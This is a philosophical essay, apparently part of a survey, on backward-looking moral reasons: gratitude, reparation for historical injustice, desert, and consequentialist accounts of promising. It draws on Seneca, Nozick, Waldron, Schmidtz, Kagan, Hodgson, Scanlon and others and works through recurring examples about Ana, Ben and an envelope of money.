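But a gift differs from a loan. Weiss argues that a benefactor who helps you so that she can demand something later has lent you something. Repaying a gift as if it were a loan can also be insulting. If you sent Ana three nights' wages the next morning, she might think you were rejecting her kindness. Roberts and Telech point out that you can repay money whatever you feel about the lender, whereas a grateful person wants to return a kindness at least partly for its own sake.

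It is also unclear what would settle a debt of gratitude. Kant called gratitude a sacred duty, meaning one you can never fully discharge, because your benefactor acted first and whatever you do for her will be a response. Manela suggests a possible exception, in which you help a stranger and only afterwards discover that she had once helped you. Seneca took a more cheerful view of the lasting tie. Repaying a moneylender ends your relationship with him, but after you return a favour, the two of you are still connected and a friendship continues.

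The debt model has most trouble explaining why a benefactor can't demand repayment. In *On Benefits*, Seneca found it hard to say whether it was more shameful to repudiate a benefit or to ask for its repayment. Roberts and Telech explain that generosity is giving without requiring a return, so a generous person who demands one is being inconsistent.

The philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that there are no duties of gratitude, because a duty to your benefactor would give her a right to demand that you fulfil it, and she has no such right. In his view, ungrateful people have a fault of character but don't breach an obligation. Others deny that a duty to someone always gives that person such a right. Attie-Picker, in *Against the Entitlement Model of Obligation*, argues that you can have an obligation to someone who is not entitled to have you fulfil it.

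These philosophers still have to say what Ana may do if you are ungrateful. Manela and Segal think she may remonstrate with you, that is, forcefully remind you of reasons you already have. Martin, in *What Kind of a Debt Is a Debt of Gratitude?*, thinks she may urge you to be grateful and feel let down if you aren't, but may not demand gratitude or resent its absence. Roberts and Telech doubt that a generous person would complain at all, unless she were a parent teaching a child. None of them thinks that Ana can demand the envelope. But if the businessman ruined his rescuer for a slightly higher profit, it would be hard to believe that he had merely shown bad character without wronging her.

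Claudia Card suggests thinking of the beneficiary as a trustee instead of a debtor. Someone who does you a favour shows that she trusts you to respond well, and you can be proud of that trust rather than anxious to return the favour. Berkovski (2014), in *Gratitude, Self-Interest, and Love*, is more sceptical. He argues that if goodwill is a form of love, it requires no reward, so it makes no sense to look for a proportionate return. This is a serious objection to the debt model, but less serious if gratitude isn't meant as a reward.

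### Recognising goodwill

One alternative is that gratitude shows a benefactor that you recognise her goodwill. Fred Berger, in an influential 1975 article, stressed that it expresses your belief that she cares about you. He also thought that after a great kindness, only a return that obviously involves sacrifice could adequately show what you feel.

A. D. M. Walker raised a problem for the view that showing gratitude is the only point of returning a favour. If it were, you would have no reason to help your benefactor secretly, for example by pushing the envelope under Ana's door without a note. But someone who lost interest in helping once he realised he wouldn't get the credit would seem ungrateful. Walker concluded that a grateful person's main reason for returning a favour is that it will be good for the benefactor.

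Reasons of gratitude differ from those of ordinary beneficence because you have them only towards somebody who has helped you. On Telech's account, a grateful person typically sees a benefit as coming from goodwill, values it as such, and wants to give thanks for it.

T. M. Scanlon holds that gratitude includes an awareness that someone's action has changed your relationship with them. This account fits gratitude between strangers and new friends well. Manela objects that two very close friends may already be willing to make great sacrifices for each other. When one of them does so, their relationship may not change, yet the other may owe a great deal of gratitude.

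### The good that gratitude does

Some accounts justify gratitude by its good effects. The sociologist Georg Simmel called it "the moral memory of mankind" and thought that society as we know it would break apart without it, according to First Things' *Simmel, Faithfulness and Gratitude*. This is plausible, because if people remember and return kindnesses, others can be kind without first negotiating a contract. Lear (2024), in *Gratitude and Human Flourishing*, argues that gratitude is also crucial to a happy and meaningful life.

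A forward-looking account can explain more of the earlier cases than one might expect. Thanking the person who was looking for a taxi wouldn't encourage anyone to help, but thanking the niece might encourage her to try again. If people returned favours to strangers chosen at random, nobody would expect their own kindness to be returned. Adam Smith similarly justified our greater gratitude for help that succeeds by appealing to its social usefulness.

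The usual reply is that these are the wrong kind of reasons. Believing that you will recover from an illness might do you good, but only evidence that you will recover supports the belief. Telech mentions a demon who threatens to torture you and other innocent people unless you admire him. The threat gives you a good reason to try to admire him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Likewise, someone who returns Ana's kindness only to promote cooperation in the neighbourhood may be a good citizen, but if he doesn't think Ana deserves anything, it is hard to see how he is grateful to her.

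A defender of the forward-looking account can accept this. The good effects of gratitude might give us reason to raise people to be grateful, even though grateful people think about what somebody did for them. Those effects would explain why it is good that people respond to the past in this way, but they would not show that each grateful act is right because of its own effects. In the envelope case everyone else is equally well off whoever gets the money, so the defender has to appeal to the general usefulness of being a grateful person.

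### How gratitude differs from promising

Because other people can give you duties of gratitude, you might want to avoid their favours. Kant thought at one stage that accepting a favour put you in a shameful position, though he later softened this view. Card thinks that benefactors may sometimes need to ask permission before doing a favour. Nobody needs this protection against duties created by their own promises, because they can decline to make them.

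A promise also usually settles what you have to do. Herman (2014), in *Thinking About Imperfect Duties*, describes imperfect duties, such as beneficence, as requiring an end rather than an action. Gratitude is usually like this too. If you promised Ana the envelope, you would break your word by giving it to Ben and taking her out to dinner, but if instead she had nursed you, the dinner might be a good way to thank her. Her past kindness gives you a reason to give her the envelope, but often not a decisive one.

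Segal identifies four things that can reduce this freedom, all present in the case of the two shops. The original benefit was very large, the businessman may never have another chance to return it, going elsewhere would cost him far less than it would save his rescuer, and she has asked him to do it. Her request adds to his reasons, although a benefactor's request doesn't normally settle how you must show gratitude.

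A promisee can release you from a promise, but Herman has argued elsewhere that a benefactor can't waive a duty of gratitude. If Ana says she doesn't want the envelope, you should probably not force it on her, but you would still be ungrateful if you took this as permission to stop caring how her life goes. A benefactor can lose her claim by behaving badly, and insisting on a return may count as behaving badly. A promisee who insists on performance, by contrast, is only using a right that you gave her.

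Finally, you can keep a promise grudgingly, but whether you can grudgingly do what gratitude requires depends on what gratitude includes. Ross admitted that he used the word loosely, to mean returning services from any motive, because he thought we have duties to act but no duties to have particular motives. On his usage, you do your duty even if you hand Ana the envelope grudgingly. Roberts and Telech would say that you haven't been grateful, and Ana would probably agree if she noticed your reluctance.

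## Reparation and desert

Reparation gives you a reason to help someone because you harmed them, much as gratitude gives you a reason to help someone because they helped you. Lovett and Riedener imagine that you turn your car without checking your mirror properly and knock over a cyclist, who breaks a leg. You now have a stronger reason to help this cyclist than to help another whose identical injury you had nothing to do with. The envelope case has the same structure if you smashed Ana's bicycle and not Ben's.

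### Compensating a victim and helping someone in need

Victims usually need help, so reparation can look like ordinary beneficence. The difference is clearer when somebody else meets the need. Suppose you wrongfully deprive Ana of her bicycle and her insurer buys her a new one. *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (Harrison 2021) defends the view that you still owe her something. Harrison uses "compensation" for any effort to offset a loss, such as an insurer's payment after a flood. Reparation has to come from the wrongdoer, and it can include an apology as well as money. Restitution is the return of the very thing that somebody took, and it can come from whoever now holds that thing.

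Reparation should also fit the harm. Lovett and Riedener point out that it would be odd to buy the cyclist a holiday in Hawaii or couples therapy and leave the medical bills unpaid. Someone who cared only about how well the cyclist's life went would spend the money wherever it did the most good, which might be on the therapy.

Harrison thinks you owe reparation only if you acted wrongly and somebody was injured as a result, so a careful driver who injures a jaywalker sprinting into traffic owes nothing. Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, thinks a wrong alone is enough. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man sneaks into a house and sleeps in the owner's bed while the owner is away. The owner never finds out and is no worse off, but the man has still wronged him. If Lambrecht is right, a complete record of how well off everybody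 is could still leave out a reason for redress.

### Who should have the farm

Reparation becomes harder to assess when the people involved have died. Suppose Ana's great-grandmother owned a farm, and in 1880 Ben's great-grandfather drove her off it at gunpoint. His family kept the farm, and Ben now works it for a living. Ana rents a flat and has less money than he does.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) supplies the usual terms for this kind of disagreement. Under an end-state principle, the justice of a distribution depends on who has how much, measured against a standard such as equality or the greatest total welfare. If Ana and Ben exchanged everything they have, the new distribution would be as just as the old one under such a principle, because its shape would be the same. Under a historical principle, the justice of a distribution depends on how it came about. In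 Nozick's example, whether a prisoner's small share is fair depends on whether he committed the crime, as well as on how his share compares with everyone else's.

An egalitarian using an end-state principle might therefore take some of Ben's wealth and give it to Ana, but would do the same if Ben's family had bought the farm honestly. On Nozick's own theory, you are entitled to something if you acquired it fairly when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it gave or sold it to you. Ben's title fails this test although Ben has done nothing wrong. Nozick thought that correcting an injustice would involve estimating what would have happened without it, which here means guessing whether Ana's great-grandmother would have kept the farm, sold it in a bad year or left it to a different child.

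Nozick admitted that he had no detailed theory of how to rectify past injustice. He suggested that where the historical information is missing, a society might replace the historical principle with a rough end-state rule, such as making its worst-off group as well off as possible.

### Whether an injustice can lapse

In 1992 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that some claims to redress lapse. Sanderson, in *Against Supersession*, finds three arguments in Waldron's work: nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, entitlements fade over time, and later events can overtake an injustice. Waldron calls the last of these "supersession".

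Harrison adapts one of Waldron's examples to show how it works. Three groups of explorers crash on a small planet with three supplies of resources, each large enough for one group to flourish. Group B has its own supply but also seizes part of group A's, which is plainly unjust. Generations later, an unforeseeable disaster destroys B's supply. The only other supply within reach is A's, which can keep both groups alive at subsistence level. It would now be wrong for A to shut B out, and B's continued use of A's resources is no longer unjust, although B is using them just as it did before.

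In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron bases this argument on changes in circumstances that a theory of justice makes relevant, not on the passage of time. So Ben can't keep the farm merely because 1880 was a long time ago. He would have to show that returning it would now do somebody an injustice, for example by leaving his children without a livelihood. If he owned three other farms, the argument would not help him.

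Waldron applied the supersession thesis to the land that white settlers took from the Māori in New Zealand. He argued that returning exclusive rights to it today would leave many people hungry or poor. Patton replies in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron has shown only that supersession could happen in limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. Catherine Lu and Seunghyun Song, whose work Lambrecht cites, argue that many historical injustices are still going on, so circumstances haven't changed enough for supersession.

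Harrison accepts that the argument can rule out restitution, because Ben and Ana can't both have the farm, but says it rarely rules out reparation. Ben could pay Ana something each year, apologise for what his family did, or help her buy neighbouring land when it comes up for sale. Even on the stricken planet, B could apologise to A. Waldron has since said that supersession applies to the return of property and not to compensation for the original wrong.

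### Whether Ana has a claim at all

Ana was not alive in 1880, so her claim over the theft needs an explanation. The eviction changed where her great-grandmother's family lived and probably whom the children married. Without it, different people would have been born, and Ana would not exist. It is therefore hard to base her claim on the theft having left her worse off than she would have been. Derek Parfit called this kind of puzzle the non-identity problem.

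Lambrecht considers other definitions of injury. On one, an event injures people if it leaves them below the level of a minimally good life. Descendants of Jews who fled pogroms and now live comfortably in North America would then have no claim, which he finds implausible. Another possibility is to treat the victim as a group, such as a nation or a tribe, that existed before the theft and still exists. David Heyd, in a paper in the special issue *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, denies that this avoids the problem.

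Even if we could identify Ana's injury, we would have to connect it with the theft, and many events since 1880 could have made her poor anyway. We might count the theft as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of events sufficient to produce her poverty. Lambrecht objects that this makes people responsible for too much. Suppose someone parks across your driveway, so you take the bus, and terrorists attack it. The parking is a cause of your injuries by this test, but the person who parked there doesn't owe you redress for the attack.

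Ana's claim for the farm itself avoids the non-identity problem, since on Harrison's account a rightful owner can ask for her property back whether or not its loss has injured her. But supersession threatens that claim. A claim to reparation for an injury survives supersession but faces the non-identity problem. Lambrecht's solution is to base reparation on the wrong instead of the injury. He also notes that several philosophers describe a chain of wrongs that reaches the present. If Ana inherited a debt that Ben's family never paid, Ben wrongs her by refusing to pay it now, when she already exists.

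This solution depends on whether such a claim can pass from the dead to the living. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, argues that nobody has a right to control property after death, and that the interests of the living explain anything we seem to owe the dead. If Lam is right, the case for helping Ana would have to appeal to what living people need or can reasonably expect, not just to the fact that her great-grandmother would have wanted her to have the farm.

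### Reparation that looks forward

Some philosophers have other reasons for basing reparation on the future. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò argues in *Reconsidering Reparations* (2022) that slavery and colonialism built an unjust world order, and that reparation is the project of building a just one. On his view, those who have inherited the advantages and liabilities of the old order should bear more of the burden. Loewe's *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice* (2024) also bases compensation on the present consequences of past injustice, and gives weight to what citizens now legitimately expect to keep.

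On Loewe's approach, Ben's expectation of keeping the farm is a reason against returning it, but Ana may have a claim to help with any disadvantage the theft has left her. On Táíwò's approach, the main question is whether Ana and Ben live under fair arrangements for land, housing and credit. Returning the farm might help create such arrangements, but so might a land reform that took land from many owners, with Ben's family contributing a larger share because of how it got its land.

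Suppose the land reform succeeds, and every landless household gets a good plot. Ana gets one, and so does a neighbour whose family lost its farm in a flood. Lambrecht supports reforms of this kind but thinks they are incomplete, because they don't single out the wrongdoers, respond to what was wrong about their actions, or require anyone to apologise. Ben's family could still maintain that it came by the farm honestly. If Ana still has a complaint against them, and it seems to me that she does, then reparation requires more than fair arrangements.

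Táíwò's view may not be entirely forward-looking. If Ben should pay more only because he can afford to, an equally rich family that made its money honestly should pay the same. If he should pay more than that family, part of the reason is his own family's past, and the view combines a forward-looking aim with a backward-looking way of sharing the cost.

### What people deserve things for

Nozick counted distribution according to moral merit as a historical principle too. Joel Feinberg used the term "desert base" for whatever someone deserves something for. A complete desert claim includes a person, a thing the person deserves and a base, as in "Ana deserves the envelope for clearing the flooded hall". The usual bases are character, effort and achievement.

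Most writers place the basis of desert in the past. James Rachels wrote that "what people deserve always depends on what they have done in the past". Feinberg allows desert to rest on "some possessed characteristic or prior activity", which leaves room for Ross's view that people deserve happiness for their virtue, a characteristic they have now.

Desert usually differs from reparation in who has the reason to act. Only you owe Ana reparation for the bicycle you smashed, but anybody holding the envelope would have the same reason to reward her for clearing the hall. There are exceptions, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Hans, who deserves praise from his teacher and not from just anyone. But a person who has had a long run of undeserved bad luck might deserve some good luck without deserving it from anybody in particular.

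John Rawls doubted that we can deserve much, because even our willingness to make an effort depends on fortunate circumstances we can take no credit for. Schmidtz (2008), in *How to Deserve*, replies that if we had to deserve everything that made our efforts possible, nobody could ever deserve anything. He distinguishes being lucky from being merely lucky. Ana was lucky to be strong enough to clear the hall, but not merely lucky, because she also did the work. Schmidtz notes that we admire a great painting even though it did nothing to deserve its beauty. He admits that this doesn't refute a determined sceptic, and thinks we have to choose whether to treat people as able to deserve things.

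### Deserving something afterwards

Schmidtz also questions whether the basis for desert has to come before the thing deserved. Someone who receives a surprisingly good job offer may vow to work hard to deserve it, and nobody tells her it is too late because only the past counts. In another example, two students win scholarships through a clerical error. One works hard and gets excellent grades, while the other parties through her first year and is expelled for cheating. Schmidtz thinks the first deserved her scholarship and the second didn't, although neither had done anything to earn it when she received it.

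He explains this by distinguishing rewards from opportunities. A reward settles the account for something you have already done, whereas an opportunity comes first and you settle the account by what you do with it. He calls the first model compensatory and the second promissory. He thinks Rachels overlooked the promissory model because Rachels wanted to show that people deserve things for their actions, not their natural gifts, and wasn't considering actions that come after the benefit.

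This is a smaller change than it may seem. Schmidtz has moved the moment from which we look back, but we still judge the two students after a year by what they have done. A judge who saw them only on the day they received the money could not tell them apart.

Schmidtz also suggests that a job candidate can deserve a chance now because of what she would do with it. This is closer to a prediction, since he says that a hiring committee should treat her past performance as evidence of how she will do, much as you might choose Ana for the envelope because she has always spent money wisely. He adds that the committee is judging her character, not merely betting on results. But she has that character now, so this kind of desert doesn't depend on any particular past event.

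Schmidtz does not extend the promissory model to punishment. If we jailed an innocent man and jail turned him into a criminal, his later crimes would make our treatment of him worse rather than show that he had deserved it.

### Putting numbers on desert

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists hold that right acts lead to outcomes in which more welfare goes to those who deserve it. Fred Feldman proposed a theory of this kind in *Adjusting Utility for Justice* (1995), arguing that a pleasure adds more value to the world if the person who enjoys it deserves it. Suppose deserved welfare counts double, and Ana deserves the envelope but Ben doesn't. If it is worth 10 units of welfare to either of them, giving it to Ana produces 20 units of value and giving it to Ben produces 10. You should then choose Ben only if he would gain more than 20 units of welfare.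 This resembles Ross's suggestion that a promise multiplies the weight of a benefit.

In *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), Shelly Kagan holds that each person deserves a certain level of welfare, and that the outcome gets worse, from the standpoint of desert, as the person's welfare moves away from that level in either direction. On a graph, the value forms a mountain with its peak at the deserved level. Suppose that Ana and Ben both start at 0, that Ana deserves to be at 10 and Ben at 0, and that we subtract from total welfare one unit for each unit by which anyone is above or below the deserved level. If Ana gets the envelope, both are at their deserved levels, and the total is 10. If Ben gets it, each is 10 units from the deserved level, so the total is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

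| | Total welfare | Deserved welfare counts double | One unit off for each unit away from the deserved level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the envelope | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben gets the envelope | 10 | 10 | −10 |

On Kagan's approach, people can also have too much. If the envelope were worth 30 units to Ana, she would end up 20 above the level she deserves, and the total would still be 10. The slopes need not be equal. Kagan thinks it may be worse if a good person has too little than too much, and the reverse for a bad person. He also discusses comparative desert. If Ana and Ben both deserve 10 and Ana has 15, fairness between them is a reason to raise Ben above 10, although that is more than he deserves considered alone.

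These theories let a consequentialist prefer Ana, but they don't explain why she deserves 10. That number has to come from her week in the flooded hall, and nobody could work it out from the welfare levels alone. Building the past into the value of an outcome, a method examined in a later section, suits desert fairly well because everyone has the same reason to want deserving people to do well. It suits reparation less well because not everyone shares your duty to replace Ana's bicycle.

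### Whether blame needs the past

The most disputed use of desert is in blame. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that we should praise and blame people to influence what they do. Manuel Vargas, in *Building Better Beings* (2013), justifies the whole practice of holding people responsible on the grounds that it tends to make us more sensitive to moral reasons. Derk Pereboom thinks that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame simply for having done wrong. He would keep a form of moral protest, meant to reform wrongdoers, protect other people and repair relationships.

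One difficulty is that blaming an innocent person might also have good effects. Vargas can answer that a practice works better if people blame only those who did wrong. As with gratitude, the good effects would justify the practice, while the people taking part would still look to the past. The disagreement is then about whether anything besides those effects makes the blame appropriate.

*Moral Responsibility Must Look Back* (2024) argues that removing every backward-looking ground from the practice of holding people responsible abolishes moral responsibility rather than revising it. We hold people responsible partly because we think they deserve punishment or reward simply for what they did. The paper concludes that the clearest cases of responsibility must include desert and retribution.

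This is a claim about what responsibility is, and it doesn't show that anybody is responsible. The 2024 article concedes that it does not rebut scepticism, and suggests that forward-looking theorists might instead adopt Myisha Cherry's idea of anger as a form of love, without blameworthiness. Pereboom could accept all of this and reply that we should give up responsibility in that sense. The argument is a bigger problem for someone who justifies blame wholly by its effects and also claims to describe what we already do.

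### One source for promises, gratitude and reparation

Promises, gratitude and reparation all give you a reason that strangers lack. Ross treated them as separate duties. Lovett and Riedener think this leaves morality needlessly untidy, and try to derive all three from contact with value, the idea they use to explain gratitude. Just as contact with Ana's benevolence strengthens your reason to help her, contact with something bad strengthens your reason to put it right. You can also be in contact with a good or bad thing because one of your own dispositions shows itself in it.

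A broken leg is bad, so everyone has some reason to help a person with one. Your reason to help this cyclist is stronger because your carelessness showed itself in the broken leg. It didn't show itself in the cyclist's marriage, which explains why you should pay for the doctor but not the therapist. Lovett and Riedener also imagine that you knocked the cyclist down on purpose so that a friend could win a race worth $10,000. The cyclist's inability to compete shows itself in the friend's victory, so the friend should help pay too. Ben might owe Ana something for the same reason, though his connection to the theft is much more distant.

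This account explains promises by starting from whatever interest they serve. Suppose it is an interest in having one's expectations met. Your friend's expectation that you will collect her from the airport would ordinarily give you only a slight reason to go. But because you created that expectation by using your ability to make promises, you are in contact with it, and the reason becomes weighty. If you let her down, you remain in contact with her frustrated interest and should at least pay for her taxi.

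Lovett and Riedener's theory still relies on facts about the past, and it offers a single explanation of why they matter. If two cyclists have identical broken legs and differ only in how they were injured, that difference determines which of them you are in contact with. Lovett and Riedener also say that their theory, unlike utilitarianism, gives different people different reasons and doesn't always require us to promote what is good.

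The explanation works best for ordinary injuries. It works less well when an insurer has already replaced Ana's bicycle. If contact only strengthens reasons that everyone has, no reason should be left to strengthen once the loss is gone. Lovett and Riedener could reply that you have also damaged your relationship with Ana, and that an apology would repair it. That reply is less convincing in the case of the man who slept in a stranger's bed, since he had no relationship with the owner and did not affect the owner's welfare.

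Promises are harder still. If a robber makes you promise to bring him money tomorrow, your promise may raise his expectations as much as your promise to your friend raised hers. The theory then implies that you have a weighty reason to pay him, unless the interest that promises serve somehow excludes robbers. Lovett and Riedener acknowledge that they haven't explained why coerced promises fail to bind. They also leave open which interest promises serve, so their account still depends heavily on which theory of promising is right.

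Lovett and Riedener also face a difficulty with contact itself, which they need to be narrower than causation. In their example, two of your ancestors met while admiring a beautiful church a thousand years ago. You would not exist without the church's beauty, but you have no special reason to care about the church. They then consider a gentle person who hurts somebody on a bad day, apparently out of character, and answer that the person was disposed to hurt someone when exactly those things went wrong. But if dispositions can be that specific, the church's beauty was disposed to bring together exactly those two people in those circumstances, and you may be in contact with it after all.

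Lovett and Riedener allow that their account of contact might fail and that some other special relation might still unify these duties. A description of that relation would have to do more than repeat Ross's original list of promises, kindnesses and injuries.

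## Explaining these reasons by expectations, practices and good effects

Lovett and Riedener leave open which interest promises serve. Most consequentialists would say it is our interest in being able to rely on one another. If that interest explained the whole duty, last spring's promise to Ana would matter only because of its effects on her plans and feelings since. But promises seem to bind us simply because we made them, so they are a hard test for a forward-looking view.

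### Fulfilling an expectation

Suppose giving the envelope to either Ana or Ben would do 10 units of good. Because you promised it to Ana, she has put down a deposit on a new bicycle. If she doesn't get the money, she will lose 3 units on the deposit and 1 more from being upset. Giving the envelope to Ben therefore does 10 − 4 = 6 units of good, compared with 10 for giving it to Ana. According to act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, you should give it to Ana unless Ben would gain more than 14 units.

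Bentham, Sidgwick and other utilitarians explained promises in roughly this way. Narveson (1971) defended the account in *Promising, Expecting, and Utility* when, he wrote, many people regarded it as a dead horse. Liberman explains that a promise is often more useful than a statement of intention because people who make promises can expect disapproval if they break them, which makes them more likely to perform. Narveson adds that the promisee benefits even before the promised act, since she can look forward to it and plan around it.

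The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah listed five features of promising that the account explains, though he did not endorse it. You have to communicate a promise, because Ana can't plan around something you resolved in private. She has to accept it, because she won't count on the envelope if she turns it down. Some promises bind more strongly than others because they create firmer expectations. You may break a promise to prevent a disaster, because that would be worse than the disappointment. And a promise obtained by threats or fraud doesn't bind, because promising would be less useful if it did. Lovett and Riedener could not explain why you needn't pay a robber who made you promise him money. A consequentialist can answer that paying him would encourage robbers, even if he confidently expects the money.

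Walter Sinnott-Armstrong treats the varying strength of promises as evidence for consequentialism. We have a stronger duty to keep a promise when breaking it would do more harm, so he concludes that the harm makes the duty strong. Michael Gill replies that the strength depends on how much the promisee values the promise being kept, and Nikil Mukerji replies that it depends on the harm to the promisee. These usually vary together, so the pattern alone doesn't show which view is right. But suppose that breaking your promise to Ana would hardly hurt her but would ruin the shop that was counting on her order. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, your duty to keep the promise seems to be very strong, whereas Mukerji could say that you owe Ana little and have a separate reason to help the shop.

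### Promises that nobody will check

The account has more trouble when no expectation is at stake, as with Alyssa's promise to Brendan that she would review the airline. Liberman stipulates that Brendan will never check, that nobody overheard the promise, and that Alyssa breaks casual promises so often that one more won't make her any less reliable. Writing the review would therefore do slightly more harm than good, so an act consequentialist has to say that she shouldn't write it.

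When Liberman says that Alyssa still has a weak obligation, she means that Alyssa has more than a reason to act. Good food at a restaurant is a reason to have lunch there, but you do nothing wrong by eating elsewhere. If you have promised to meet a friend there, you do something wrong by staying away without a good excuse. An act consequentialist cannot find such a requirement in Alyssa's case.

Some act consequentialists accept this. Singer, who would give up ordinary convictions before he gave up utilitarianism, thinks we need only a habit of keeping promises unless doing so brings a clear loss that outweighs the benefits. Narveson claims that most people wouldn't bother to keep a promise if the promisee clearly no longer cared. That may be true, but it doesn't cover Alyssa's case, because Brendan may still care about the review even though he won't find out about it.

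Norcross, who thinks that John should sell his grandfather's statue, suggests giving up the idea that morality requires us to do the most good. On this view, called scalar consequentialism, acts are only better or worse. John does something slightly worse by returning the statue but violates no requirement, which makes the verdict on him less harsh. The same seems to be true of someone who breaks a promise out of laziness. He does something worse than he could have, but he also violates no requirement.

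### A duty to make promises

Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, objects that if the value of reassuring people can give us a duty to keep promises, it should often give us a duty to make them.

In Cholbi's example, Matilda and Ned are perfect for each other, but their past relationships have made them wary. Both would feel much more secure if they married, and their friends would be happier. Marrying involves making promises, so on the utilitarian account Matilda has a duty to make them. In another example, Cecilia would be an excellent mayor and her only rival is a corrupt demagogue, so she already has a utilitarian duty to stand for election. If she promises to stand, her supporters will worry less, her rival may spend less on his campaign, and she will be less likely to back out. So on the same account she has a duty to promise as well.

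We normally think we are free to choose whether to make a promise. Cholbi argues that this freedom explains why coerced promises don't bind, since people who had no right to refuse to promise would have no grounds for complaint. He rejects the reply that Cecilia need only intend to stand, because a private intention reassures nobody. He grants that promises would add little in a world of committed utilitarians, where everybody could already count on Cecilia to stand, but utilitarians have to decide what to do in the world as it is.

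Liberman answers that we often want people to act from choice. You might rather a dinner guest said nothing about the food than praised it because etiquette requires it. Ned might likewise prefer Matilda not to marry him if she would do so only out of duty. Her promise would then do the most good only if she already had her own reasons for making it, and in that case the duty adds nothing. This answer works well for marriage but less well for Cecilia, whose supporters probably don't mind why she promised. Liberman accepts that some duties to promise remain, and counts them against the theory.

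Cholbi goes too far, though, when he concludes that if it would be wrong to break a promise, it would nearly always have been wrong not to make it. Suppose you could do 10 units of good for Ana or 12 for Ben, and you carelessly promise to help Ana, who will lose 4 units if you let her down. Keeping the promise now does 10 units of good and breaking it does 12 − 4 = 8, so you should keep it. But you would have done more good by never making it and helping Ben. Cholbi mentions a similar case involving two charities and treats it as unusual, but careless promises are common. So even on the simplest forward-looking account, a past promise can change what you ought to do by affecting somebody's plans.

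### Why anyone would believe a promise

H. A. Prichard and others pressed an older objection, that the expectation account is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it in terms of the promisee's reasons. Ana expects the envelope because she thinks your promise has given you a duty to hand it over, but on this account you have the duty only because she expects the envelope. She can't appeal to the duty as a reason to trust you, because it doesn't exist until she trusts you.

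D. H. Hodgson turned this into an argument that utilitarianism defeats itself. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 15* (2009), which also circulates as *Summary* (2015), sets out his reasoning step by step. In a society of perfect act utilitarians, you will keep your promise to Ana only if that has the best results, which it will only if she expects you to keep it. She will expect it only if she believes that you think she does. Neither of you has a reason to form the first of these beliefs, so she forms no expectation, and you have no reason to keep the promise. The same reasoning applies to telling the truth. Everyone would lose the benefits of both practices, which is a very bad result by utilitarian standards.

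One of Singer's replies is that there is only one way to tell the truth but many ways to lie. Suppose ten buses leave the square, only one goes to the station, and you are as likely as not to believe a stranger who tells you which one to take. If she names the right bus, you will catch it half the time. If she names a wrong one, your chance of catching the right one is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, because you must disbelieve her and then pick it from the other nine. A utilitarian stranger should therefore tell you the truth, and once you realise this you should believe her.

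As the handout points out, this doesn't work when there are only two possible answers. If you ask whether there is a late train, and disbelieving "yes" means believing "no", you have an even chance of being right whether the stranger lies or not. Promises are often like this, since you will either hand over the envelope or you won't.

Singer also suggests that a perfect utilitarian's promise could work as a sincere prediction. "I promise" would mean roughly that you expect to do the thing because you now think it will be best, counting the effects of disappointing the other person. But you could still change your mind whenever the balance of results changed, so Ana couldn't rely on it as firmly as on an ordinary promise. Finally, Singer says that utilitarians would have a reason to keep promises, since this supports a useful practice. Hodgson had anticipated this in his 1967 book *Consequences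 of Utilitarianism*, which argued that people who form a habit of keeping promises even when breaking them would do more good have partly stopped applying act utilitarianism.

They might still be right to form the habit. Parents who love their children will sometimes give them a small benefit when they could have given a stranger a much larger one, but it would be worse if parents didn't love their children. Hodgson's argument may show that a society would do badly if everyone always decided by the utilitarian principle, but it doesn't obviously show that the principle is false.

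Liberman doesn't think the circle is a serious problem, because we already live with a practice of promising. Hume explained what such a practice is for. Suppose your corn ripens this week and your neighbour's next week. You would both gain by helping each other, but your neighbour suspects that you won't help him once he has helped you. So neither of you helps, and both of you lose part of the harvest. A practice of promising solves this by giving people a form of words that puts their reputation at risk. If you promise to help and don't, nobody will trust you again. Hume thought that people first keep promises out of self-interest, and come to feel morally bound to keep them as they see how everyone benefits.

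In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that without a practice of promising, two people could not make promises to each other even if they could read each other's minds. He held that parents are naturally inclined to look after their children, but that nobody is naturally inclined to do something merely because he said he would.

The practice avoids the circularity by giving Ana a reason to trust you that doesn't depend on her trusting you already. But an act consequentialist still has to ask each time whether following the practice would do the most good. Liberman notes that this is burdensome and that promisors tend to be biased in their own favour when they do it.

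### Assurance without a practice

In a 1990 article, Scanlon objected that practice accounts misidentify the victim. If breaking a promise is wrong because it damages or exploits a useful practice, everybody who relies on the practice has the same complaint. But if you give Ana's envelope to Ben, Ana has a complaint that other people don't.

Scanlon replaced the practice with a general principle about deliberately raising expectations, which he called Principle F. Suppose you intentionally lead Ana to expect the envelope, knowing that she wants to be sure of getting it and aiming to give her that assurance, and you both know all this. Then you must give it to her unless she consents to your not doing so or you have some special justification. On this analysis, "I promise to be there" works much like "I will be there. Trust me." Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject the principle,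 because people who want assurance have stronger reasons for it than people who want to mislead them have against it. This justification doesn't depend on the principle's good effects.

Scanlon's theory still depends on the promisee's expectations, so the circularity objection comes back. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argue that Principle F can't be what makes Ana confident of getting the envelope, since it doesn't oblige you to give it to her until she is confident. They combine the two theories. The practice of promising gives Ana her reason to expect the envelope, and the expectation explains why you wrong her in particular by giving it to Ben.

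In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen argues that Principle F does not require Ana's expectation to come before your obligation. Both can arise at once when each of you recognises what the other is doing. The real worry is that her belief seems to be justified only once she holds it, like wishful thinking. He answers that if this ruled out her belief, it would also rule out reasoning we consider respectable. He adds that practice theories are also circular, because the first people to make promises had no practice to support and so must have kept their word out of a mistaken belief that they had a duty to. That is a puzzle about how promising began, and it gives people who make promises today no reason to doubt that the practice exists.

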